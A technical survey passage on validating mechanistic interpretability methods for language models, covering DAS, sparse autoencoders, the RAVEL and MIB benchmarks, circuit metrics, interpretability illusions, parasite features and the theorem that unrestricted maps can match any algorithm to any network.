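| Unit | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions found by a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
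| Neurons chosen by a mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Directions found by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Masked neurons, also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS directions, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Learned directions did better than neurons, but most methods scored below 50 or only slightly above it. Swapping more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so a method can't improve its overall score just by swapping more. Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the chosen attribute. Swapping the directions it learned for a city's continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Training it to leave other attributes unchanged as well greatly reduced such side effects.

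None of the five supervised methods could properly separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The methods had different training objectives, so it is more likely that Llama 2 stores these pairs together than that each method failed for its own reasons. Attributes became easier to separate deeper in the network. For country, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

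*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of comparison to more tasks and models. It has one track for circuits and another for the variables of a given algorithm. The models are Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. The tasks include multiple-choice questions, two-digit arithmetic, the sentences about Mary and John, and RAVEL's cities.

For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the label at that position. The test inputs must be chosen so that transferring the position and transferring the label lead to different answers. In an example from Muratore and Mathis, the base question's options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The source question's options are labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. If a swap transfers the position, the model should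 answer "A", the fourth label of the base. If it transfers the label, the model should answer "D".

The next table gives IIA for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer for each unit. "Simple questions" ask for the color of an object the prompt has just described, and "science questions" are the easier part of ARC, a set of school questions. Muratore and Mathis added the random directions, which indicate how high a subspace scores without any learning.

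| Unit | Position, simple questions | Position, science questions | City's continent | City's country | City's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 91 | 84 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Masked neurons | 73 | 82 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Masked principal components | 74 | 83 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Masked SAE features | 65 | 67 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 68 | 72 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Random directions | 33 | 33 | – | – | – |

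DAS scored highest in every column, by 1 to 17 points. For the cities, half of the prompts ask about an attribute that the swap should not change, so doing nothing would again score about 50. SAE features scored below masked neurons in every column. No unit did well on the carry variable in the addition task.

Tests on some variables are too easy to show differences between the candidate units. For the label of the correct answer, swapping the whole vector reached 99% or 100% at the best layer in all three models. Near the end of the network, the vector at the last token mostly has to determine the answer, so copying the whole vector copies the answer. MIB therefore also reports averages over layers. On the simple questions in Llama, swapping the whole vector averages 77%, while DAS averages 94%.

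The benchmark also compares whole attention heads with directions inside them. In the indirect-object circuit, the four S-inhibition heads carry both the position and the identity of the repeated name. Mueller and colleagues predicted how far changing each signal should shift the model's preference between the two names, and measured the squared error of the prediction. The best division into whole heads gave errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. DAS directions inside the heads reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08. The typical error, taken as the square root, fell from about 1.6 to 1.5 for position and from 1.7 to 1.4 for identity, so the directions separate the signals only somewhat better than the heads do.

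A high score applies only to inputs like those in the test. Muratore and Mathis learned directions for the position from questions with letters as labels, then tested them on questions with digits. When only the source had digits, the base took on the source's position in 92% to 96% of cases. When the base had digits, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%, although Gemma answers 95% of such questions correctly. Directions learned with DAS behaved the same way. The model must therefore use other information as well to answer questions with digits.

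Newer methods have improved on some of these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a version of DAS that passes the rotated coordinates through a nonlinear function during training. On Llama it scored 89 for a city's continent, 79 for its country and 79 for its language, 6 to 15 points more than DAS. It did not improve on DAS for the carry variable. The paper warns that flexible nonlinear methods may find variables that the model doesn't have, so these scores need more checks than those of a rotation.

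### Whether the supervised lead is fair

DAS learns its directions from the algorithm's answers under intervention, and the benchmark then scores it on new examples of the same kind. Principal components and SAE features come from the activations alone, so DAS's higher score is unsurprising, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They treat that score as a target for unsupervised methods. A lower score for SAE features means that they match the chosen variables less well, but they may still match other variables, including ones that nobody has proposed.

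The comparison between neurons, principal components and SAE features is more even. In RAVEL, a classifier selected principal components and SAE features by how well they predicted an attribute, which put them at a disadvantage to neurons, which were selected by a mask trained on interventions. MIB trained the same kind of mask for all three. SAE features still generally did not beat neurons, so the selection method can't fully explain their poor results.

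However, most of the "neurons" in MIB are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no preferred axes, so their good scores are weak evidence that individual neurons are natural units. Perhaps a trained mask can find a useful group among thousands of coordinates whichever way the axes point. Training a mask over randomly rotated axes would test this. The random directions in the table don't test it because nobody selected them for the task.

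DAS's lead over masked neurons also needs careful interpretation. Both methods use the same supervision, but DAS can choose any set of perpendicular directions, including the neuron axes, so with enough data and perfect training it should never do worse. Its better scores on new examples do show that the extra freedom helps it find something general, since directions that only fit the training pairs would not work on new ones.

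Some differences between methods come from the amount of training. Muratore and Mathis's method takes its labels from the model's own answers, so it doesn't need a complete algorithm. At its best layer, it scored 92 for the position variable on science questions in Llama, against 84 for DAS. But the published DAS baseline used fewer training steps and less varied pairs. With equal data and training, the two methods did about equally well. In one experiment on Gemma, drawing the sources from a less varied set of prompts lowered the score by 5.6 points, which is as large as many of the gaps between units in the table.

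Researchers can train an unsupervised dictionary of features once and use it for many questions, whereas they have to train DAS again for each variable. These scores don't account for that practical advantage.

### Sparse autoencoders and their errors

Sparse autoencoders are the main unsupervised alternative. For an activation vector x, the version in RAVEL computes a list of feature strengths f and a reconstruction x̂:

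f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimize the distance between x and x̂ plus the sum of the feature strengths. Including this sum favors lists with few active features. In RAVEL, the autoencoder turned 4,096 activations into 16,384 features.

This method does not reconstruct activations exactly. If an activation x is (2.0, 1.0) and its reconstruction x̂ is (1.8, 1.1), the error is (0.2, −0.1). Researchers testing a feature can drop this error, but the rest of the network then receives slightly wrong activations even before they change the feature. Adding the error back preserves the network's behavior but leaves part of the information in the error, which no feature describes.

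Marks and colleagues (2025) use SAE features to build *sparse feature circuits*. They estimate how much each feature contributes to a behavior, keep the features with the largest effects, and fix the rest at their average values. They also treat the reconstruction error as a node, which enters the circuit if its effect is large enough. A circuit can therefore be small and accurate while relying partly on a node that has no interpretation.

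On a test of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons give circuits about as small as SAE features do, but the result depended on how they estimated each unit's contribution. With integrated gradients, which average a score's sensitivity over several steps between two inputs, SAE features still gave smaller circuits. The gap closed when they switched to a method that computes the sensitivity once, in a linearized copy of the model. When neurons do poorly in a test, the method used to choose them may therefore be the cause.

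Another unsupervised method does not assume that a feature is one direction for the whole layer. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divide the activation space into thousands of regions. Each region has a center and ten directions along which nearby activations vary, so an activation is roughly a center plus an offset along that region's directions. To test the method on MIB, they trained a mask over the centers and local directions.

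| Variable in Llama 3.1 8B | SAE features | Regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| City's language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| City's country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Position of the correct option | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The regions, which are found without supervision, score nearly as well as supervised units on cities but far below them on the position variable. The comparison is a little uneven because Shafran and colleagues took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's paper and measured their own on the benchmark's validation data. In Gemma, the centers alone did as well on cities as the centers and local directions together. On the position variable, leaving out the local directions cut the score from 80 to 39. A city's attributes therefore seem to depend on which region an activation is in, while an option's position seems to depend on finer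 differences within a region.

### Scores for circuits

MIB's other track asks which components, or which connections between them, a model needs for a task. Methods rank the parts by importance, and the benchmark measures circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. For each circuit it computes

f = (score of the circuit − score with everything replaced) / (score of the full model − score with everything replaced),

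where the score is the model's preference for the right answer, and "replaced" means set to the values from a paired input with a different answer. An f of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. One measure, CPR, is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

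On the sentences about Mary and John, circuits of connections in GPT-2 small had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.27 for circuits of whole components and 0.75 for random ones. This favors connections as units, but part of the gap comes from how size is measured. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, so circuits of components reach the size limit quickly.

In 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues took first place on this track's leaderboard with the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which has an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains one ranking of the parts for all circuit sizes at once, by picking a random size at each training step. They also point out two flaws in CPR. It has no upper limit, so very high values of f at some sizes can hide low ones at others. It is also dominated by the largest circuits. For example,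 if f is 0 up to half the network and then rises to 1, the last half still adds 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25.

A CPR of 5.6 also means that the circuits' preference for the right answer, averaged over circuit sizes, is 5.6 times the full model's. These circuits leave out parts that weaken this preference. They are useful for finding what promotes the answer, but they describe the whole model poorly, since their average CMD must be at least about 4.6. To reward small circuits, Arora and colleagues propose a measure that uses IIA, which can't exceed 1, and a logarithmic scale of circuit sizes.

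### When one algorithm fits only some inputs

An average IIA doesn't show which inputs the algorithm describes well. An IIA of about 70% could mean that any swap has a 30% chance of failing. It could also mean that the algorithm describes 84% of inputs perfectly and fails whenever the base or the source is among the other 16%, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. In the second case, a researcher could keep the algorithm for most inputs and look for another one for the rest.

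In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then used DAS to look for each number, each sum of two numbers and the total. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two pairwise sums, but none fitted exactly.

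To combine algorithms, Pîslar and colleagues first test every pair of inputs under each algorithm. For each algorithm, they then collect inputs, starting with those whose swaps succeed most often, until adding another would lower the group's IIA below a chosen level. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end are assigned to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in one step. Because this algorithm always fits but explains nothing, they define the *strength* of an explanation as the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms.

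In a second task, the model evaluated logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". An algorithm can evaluate these from the inside out, or first rewrite them, in this case as "X or not Y". The task had 64 inputs. At the 100% level, single algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs, while one combination of two covered 75% and another 88%. At the 80% level, single algorithms already covered all the inputs, so combining them had no benefit.

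Combining algorithms makes an explanation more accurate but also more complicated. The groups come from the test results themselves, so a list of the inputs in each group doesn't explain why the network would treat them differently. The chosen level also applies only to swaps between inputs in the same group. A simple rule that predicted the group of a new input would be much stronger evidence that the network switches between methods.

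### Checking the measures themselves

Researchers don't know the true algorithm of a trained language model, so they can't use one to check whether IIA distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 measures on ten simulated systems with known explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a computer processor and a small transformer. For each system, the study compared a correct explanation with deliberately broken ones.

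Measures based on causal abstraction best separated the two. Measures of how well an explanation predicts outputs, or how easily a probe can read its variables, were much less reliable. But in six further experiments with subtle errors, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected the errors in only two.

A change to the four-bit network shows how IIA can miss an error. Suppose the output now flips whenever neuron 5 differs from the input a. This never happens in an ordinary run, because neuron 5 copies a. It also doesn't happen when a researcher replaces the values of neurons 1 and 2 with those from another input, because neuron 5 and a both keep their values from the base. The original algorithm therefore still has an IIA of 100% for P, although it wrongly treats neuron 5 as irrelevant. Setting neuron 5 to a random value would reveal the mistake.

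Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that includes this check, the *causal abstraction error*. It sets one or more variables at a time, compares the resulting values in the system and the explanation, and averages the differences. Some interventions also assign random values to parts that the explanation omits. The measure detected all six errors, while a version without the random values missed two.

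About 30 interventions were usually enough to detect an error in an explanation, but the number needed grew in proportion to how rare the error was. In one test, the transformer ranked a list of numbers, and the wrong explanation failed only when the first number was the smallest. With a list of ten, that happens in one case in ten, and about 25 interventions detected the error 95% of the time.

These experiments are good evidence against relying on IIA alone, but they don't settle the harder problem of trained networks. The transformer was the only neural network among the ten systems, and a compiler had written its weights from a known program. The researchers also supplied the correct translation between each system and its explanation, which DAS and similar methods have to find. Random values also bring back the problem of unnatural states. In one of the six experiments, they raised the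 error of the correct explanation, which made it harder to distinguish from the broken one.

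## Directions that pass the test without being used

Researchers who use interchange interventions infer that a network uses a part for a variable if swapping the part's value changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The swap shows only that the new value was enough to change the output. The network may normally carry the variable somewhere else, and the swap may have activated a pathway to the output that ordinary inputs never activate. This risk is greatest for learned directions, because DAS searches for any direction whose swap gives the right output.

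### One direction made from two

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden neurons in which the inference fails. Neurons 1 and 3 copy the input x, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, so it equals x.

- Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output.
- Neuron 2 would affect the output, but it never varies.
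- Neuron 3 varies with the input and determines the output.

The direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The three neurons hold (1, 0, 1) on the base input x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) on the source input x = 5. The projections onto the direction are 0.71 for the base and 3.54 for the source. To replace the base's projection with the source's, a researcher moves the base activations by 2.83 along the direction, which adds 2 to each of neurons 1 and 2.

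| Taken from the source | Neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |

The halfway direction does as well as neuron 3 for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%. Neuron 1 supplies the difference between the two inputs, and neuron 2 passes it on to the output. In an ordinary run, nothing connects these two neurons. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like neuron 1 *causally disconnected* and one like neuron 2 *dormant*, and call the result an interpretability illusion.

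### The repeated name in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. The MLP of layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use that signal. This MLP contributes little to the task. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the signal in the space of the MLP's 3,072 neurons, and for another in the residual stream just after the layer.

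The neurons of an MLP affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns their activations into the 768 numbers of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the rest of the model, and these make up the matrix's *null space*. Any direction is the sum of a part inside the null space and a part outside it. If a direction's effect depends on the part inside, removing that part should shrink the effect. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so for those directions the team instead removed the part that has no effect on the three name movers' queries.

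The table shows how much of the difference between the two names' scores each swap removed. At 100% the names are tied on average.

| Swapped | Score difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
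| The same, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the residual stream passes this check easily. The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect, and swapping the whole MLP slightly helps the model give its original answer.

These results could also mean that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, and that the swap changes only one of them. The three-neuron network can be read the same way, because its output can be written as x − x + x, with the halfway direction carrying the first x. Makelov and colleagues concede that this is possible but think it unlikely for GPT-2. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the existence of such a direction does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They also expect such directions in almost any MLP between two communicating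 parts. The MLP reads the residual stream, so some of its neurons vary with the signal, and its output matrix can write in any direction of the stream. It would be surprising if all of these MLPs contained meaningful signals that cancel.

### Is a null space a fault?

Several developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that real inputs produce activations that vary both inside and outside the null space. A faithful direction can therefore lie partly in the null space, and a check that penalizes this will reject good directions.

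Their example is neuron 3 of the small network, which everyone agrees carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap that uses only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so neuron 3 seems to fail the test.

The result in this example depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1 before the swap, as Makelov and colleagues do. Once rescaled, it is a unit vector along the output weights, so giving that projection its source value always produces the source's output, 5. Wu and colleagues mistakenly write in a footnote that rescaling would make neuron 3 look even worse. But the rescaled check doesn't help in this network either, because the halfway direction also passes. The network has a single output number, so only one direction is perpendicular to the null space, and the check reduces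 every candidate to it. GPT-2's MLP has 768 such dimensions, so the check can distinguish between candidates there, although a failure is still only a reason for suspicion.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments in their reply. They regard flipping 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find anything, in a model that gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They add that the score difference can halve without changing the model's answer, for instance when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three such directions together would flip the answer.

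In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may match only a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer. This objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

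The two groups agree on where GPT-2 carries the signal. Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the 2024 version of the illusion paper. The remaining dispute is mostly over which claim to make. A swap in this MLP can shift GPT-2's answer, but the −8% for the whole MLP is good evidence that the model doesn't normally send the position of the name through it.

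### Activations the network never produces

In the small network, the swap produces the state (3, 2, 1), although neuron 2 is 0 on every real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1. If the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1), taking the first coordinate from the source gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, some swap of coordinates gives a point outside it. They also tested three methods in language models, including Boundless DAS and sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and each produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

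An unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore whatever is unnatural about it. It becomes a problem when it activates something that real inputs leave silent. In one of their examples, three hidden units read four numbers, a, b, c and d, and the network answers "A" if any unit is above zero:

- Unit 1 is ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5).
- Unit 2 is ReLU(b − 0.5).
- Unit 3 is ReLU(a + b − c − d).

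The two inputs of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), activate unit 1 and unit 2 respectively. The two inputs of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. Unit 3 is inactive on all four inputs. A researcher adds the class A average minus the class B average, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B input and gets (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This changes the answer to "A" as hoped, but only because it raises unit 3 to 0.5. Adding the same difference to the second B input also changes the answer to "A", but through unit 1, which the first class A input also activates.

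As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In this example, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates no unit, so the answer no longer changes. But the same correction undoes the change for the second B input, where unit 3 played no part, so losing the effect does not prove that a hidden unit caused it.

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem during training by adding a penalty to DAS for altered activations that lie far from natural ones with the intended values. On the price comparisons in Alpaca, a small penalty made the activations more natural without lowering IIA. On artificial data, directions trained only to keep activations natural transferred better to new classes than directions trained only on outputs. But the penalty applies to both harmless and harmful departures, and they have no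 general method for telling the two apart.

### Parasite features

Neuron 2 in the small network never varies, which a researcher can check for. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the network regularly uses both directions, for different things.

Their thought experiment starts from an English language model in which some direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Values above 0 lead to "are" and values below 0 lead to "is". "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" both have the value −0.5. They then add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before.

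The man's sentence is the base, with gender and number values of (−1, −0.5), and the woman's is the source, with values of (1, −0.5). A swap along the direction halfway between the two axes adds 1 to each coordinate of the base and gives (0, 0.5), so the model continues with "are". The opposite swap moves the woman's sentence to (0, −1.5), and the model still continues with "is". By this test, the subject's gender controls the number of the verb, a rule that no competent model of English would follow. The number value of 0.5 isn't unusual, since plural subjects often produce such values.

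A real model has no such inert neuron, but it does have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects. Sutter and colleagues call a learned feature a *parasite feature* if it links a *discriminative direction*, which separates the inputs, to a causally independent *steering direction*, which changes the output. They define "causally independent" only informally, so calling a feature parasitic takes some judgement. They count two directions as independent if they concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along one does not shift the point at which the other changes the output.

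### When a linear map can find one

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, an invertible linear map can always create such a feature. Suppose the proposed algorithm has one binary variable.

1. **Steering.** Beyond +t along the steering direction, the model gives the output that the algorithm gives when the variable is 1. Below −t, it gives the output for 0.
2. **Discrimination.** Along the discriminative direction, all inputs for which the variable is 1 lie beyond +d, and all others lie below −d.
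3. **Sufficient separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and g/w > (m + t)/(2d). Here m is the largest size of any ordinary value along the steering direction, g is the smallest distance between the size of such a value and t, and w is the widest spread of one class along the discriminative direction.

The proof constructs a map whose first coordinate reads along the discriminative direction and writes along the steering direction. If the two directions are at right angles, swapping this coordinate shifts the base along the steering direction by λ times the difference between source and base along the discriminative direction. λ can be anything between (m + t)/(2d) and g/w.

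For example, let t = 3, d = 1, m = 1, g = 2 and w = 0.2. Then λ must lie between 2 and 10, so we can choose λ = 3. A swap between the classes shifts the base by at least 3 × 2 = 6, which takes it from −1 or higher to at least 5, past the threshold of 3. A swap within a class shifts it by at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which takes it from 1 or lower to at most 1.6, still below the threshold. This argument holds even if the model does not connect the two directions.

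The proof also requires the model to give the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, a premise the list omits. For swaps within a class, the proof shows only that the output stays the same, so the result matches the algorithm only if the model's original answer did. A model that adds correctly meets this condition. The model in the thought experiment doesn't, because it outputs "is" after "the woman" where the algorithm outputs "are". For that model, the theorem covers only swaps between genders.

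Rotations are more limited because they must read and write along the same direction and can't amplify a difference. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can still produce parasite features if d > m + t and the spreads of a class along the two directions add up to less than 2g. In the example, d would have to be more than 4 instead of 1. The printed proof combines the directions with a minus sign, which pushes the output the wrong way, but changing it to a plus sign fixes the proof. Restricting DAS to rotations therefore makes parasite features harder to find but doesn't rule them out.

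### Gender agreement and the carried one

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation vector and then stretches the plane of the first two coordinates. The intervention swaps the first coordinate.

In Pythia-1B, the map was trained on 400 pairs of sentences to make feminine subjects take plural verbs, then tested on 50 new pairs. Swaps had a strong effect in many layers, more than with rotations alone. The same was true of Qwen2 1.5B. But in GPT-2 medium, rotations alone did just as well. At the best layer, either kind of map shifted the odds between the two verb forms about twelvefold, so a rotation can also make gender appear to control the verb.

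Nobody would seriously propose this rule, so the second task matters more. It concerns the carry variable in two-digit addition, which searches using rotations had failed to find in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping in the carry value from a source problem with no carry should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Such swaps succeeded with the more flexible map, most often at layer 20, so a researcher might well have concluded that the carry variable had been found.

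Three further results are evidence against that conclusion. First, the team trained the same kind of map to make the carry add or subtract some other number n instead of 10. The map succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases for every n from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition uses the carry to add 7, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses the carry to add 10.

For the second result, Sutter and colleagues mapped the learned plane. They moved a random test prompt to each point and colored the point by how the model's answer changed. Before any intervention, prompts with and without a carry lie in a region where the answer stays the same. The two groups are separated along one diagonal, and the regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie at opposite ends of the other diagonal. The plot for gender and verb number has the same structure.

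As a control, the team drew the plot for a task Pythia-1B really performs, matching the verb to a singular or plural subject. The singular prompts lie in the region that produces singular verbs and the plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones, so a single direction can both separate the prompts and steer the output. The position of the prompts is better evidence than the right angle between the diagonals, because stretching the plane can change an angle without moving any prompt into another region.

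The team removed the whole learned plane from the activations at layer 20, and Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average (standard deviation 0.13). About 45% of all pairs of final digits produce a carry, so a model that had lost the carry information should make far more mistakes. Llama therefore hardly needs the plane to add, even though intervening on it is enough to change the answer. The model may still represent the carry elsewhere, perhaps non-linearly.

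### What the checks can and cannot detect

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a part, but the result depends on what one removes. In the three-neuron network, removing only the halfway direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0. The direction looks essential because removing it activates neuron 2. Removing neurons 1 and 2 together gives (0, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Removing the whole plane, as in the addition task, is therefore safer. Even then, a small drop is not conclusive, because other components can compensate for the loss. Ablation also doesn't apply to a task the model never performs, such as matching verbs to gender.

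Testing on new inputs identifies directions that merely fit the training examples, like those that DAS found in the untrained copy of Alpaca, but it does not identify parasite features. In another test on Llama, Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" so that food led to the verdict "negative" and entertainment to "positive". On nouns and adjectives not used in training, swaps between the two topics still made the intended verdict about 37 times as probable relative to the other. The feature transferred because both directions were general, even though the link between topic and verdict was spurious. Training the same map on a deliberately absurd algorithm, as with the numbers from 1 to 9, is a better control for this problem.

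Geometric checks are appealing because they take little compute. The simplest one measures how far a swap moves the activations from natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this check on four language models with up to seven billion parameters. They added extra pathways that are inactive on every test prompt but can become active during an intervention. They then switched these pathways off to see which successful swaps had depended on them.

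On sentences that call for "he" or "she", two common distance measures ranked a spurious success as more unnatural than a genuine one only 21% to 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the spurious successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more conspicuous kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on these sentences came mainly through those pathways. For subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5 7B.

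After the swap, their own check confines each later MLP neuron to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The check ranked spurious successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed single neurons out of their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models. The check may miss parasite features in the same way, since the model may regularly use their steering direction.

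In GPT-2 small, nearly all of DAS's successes came mainly through planted pathways. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers during training cut that share to under 5%, but only when DAS could also reach the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen blocked the directions that carry the real signal, most of the remaining successes on the "he" or "she" sentences were still spurious.

In the same models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful swaps with standard methods depended on neurons outside their natural range, which suggests that this crudest kind of failure is rare. But in the planted models, the same criterion detected at most 2.6% of the spurious successes that worked through unusual combinations, so such successes could be common in ordinary experiments without anyone noticing.

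## Whether any network can be matched to any algorithm

Parasite features can pass an interchange test even when the change of coordinates is only a rotation. The definition of modular features is much more permissive, since it accepts any invertible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with this freedom, and under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. A perfect IIA would then be no evidence about how the network works.

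### The five premises

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those whose source run already contains an intervention. It assumes the following:

1. The inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many.
2. No layer loses information. Two different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
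4. The algorithm's order of computation fits the network's. Each variable can have its own neuron, with causes in earlier layers than their effects, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task on every input.

### How the proof works

In a simple example, a layer's two neurons hold the input bits p and q, and the network outputs true when their sum exceeds 1.5, so it computes "p and q". The proposed algorithm first computes V, which is true when p equals q, and then outputs true if V is true and p is 1. Its output matches the network's on all four inputs.

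Take (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. With V from the source, the algorithm has V true and p equal to 1, so it outputs true. No rotation makes the network do the same, because swapping the projection onto a single direction never raises the neurons' sum above 1.21. An unrestricted change of coordinates can do it. It numbers the four activation states and writes each state's number into both new coordinates:

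| Input | Neurons | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

The first coordinate stands for V, and the second is the spare. Each identifies the whole input, so the first determines V (1 and 4 mean true). The swap combines the source's first coordinate with the base's second and gives (1, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can decide which neuron values it stands for. The algorithm's answer for this swap is true, so we pick values with a sum above 1.5, such as (2, 0). We give each of the other 11 mixed pairs its own neuron values on the correct side of the threshold. All 16 swaps now match, and the IIA is 100%. The network still only adds p and q, and the algorithm's answers are stored in the change of coordinates, which works like a lookup table.

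The general proof repeats this layer by layer. Countably many inputs produce countably many activation states, even after every possible swap, but a single real-valued coordinate has uncountably many values, so each coordinate can hold a different code for every state. The third premise ensures enough spare activations with the right output for all the mixed codes. The resulting function may be highly discontinuous. But if the number of inputs is finite, a continuous function also works, so requiring continuity would not solve the problem.

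### How plausible the premises are

The first premise holds for text and digital images but not for lists of real numbers, although a computer can store only finitely many such lists. The proof also needs a coordinate that can hold an unlimited number of codes, so the theorem strictly applies only to idealized networks. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, far fewer than the number of possible texts.

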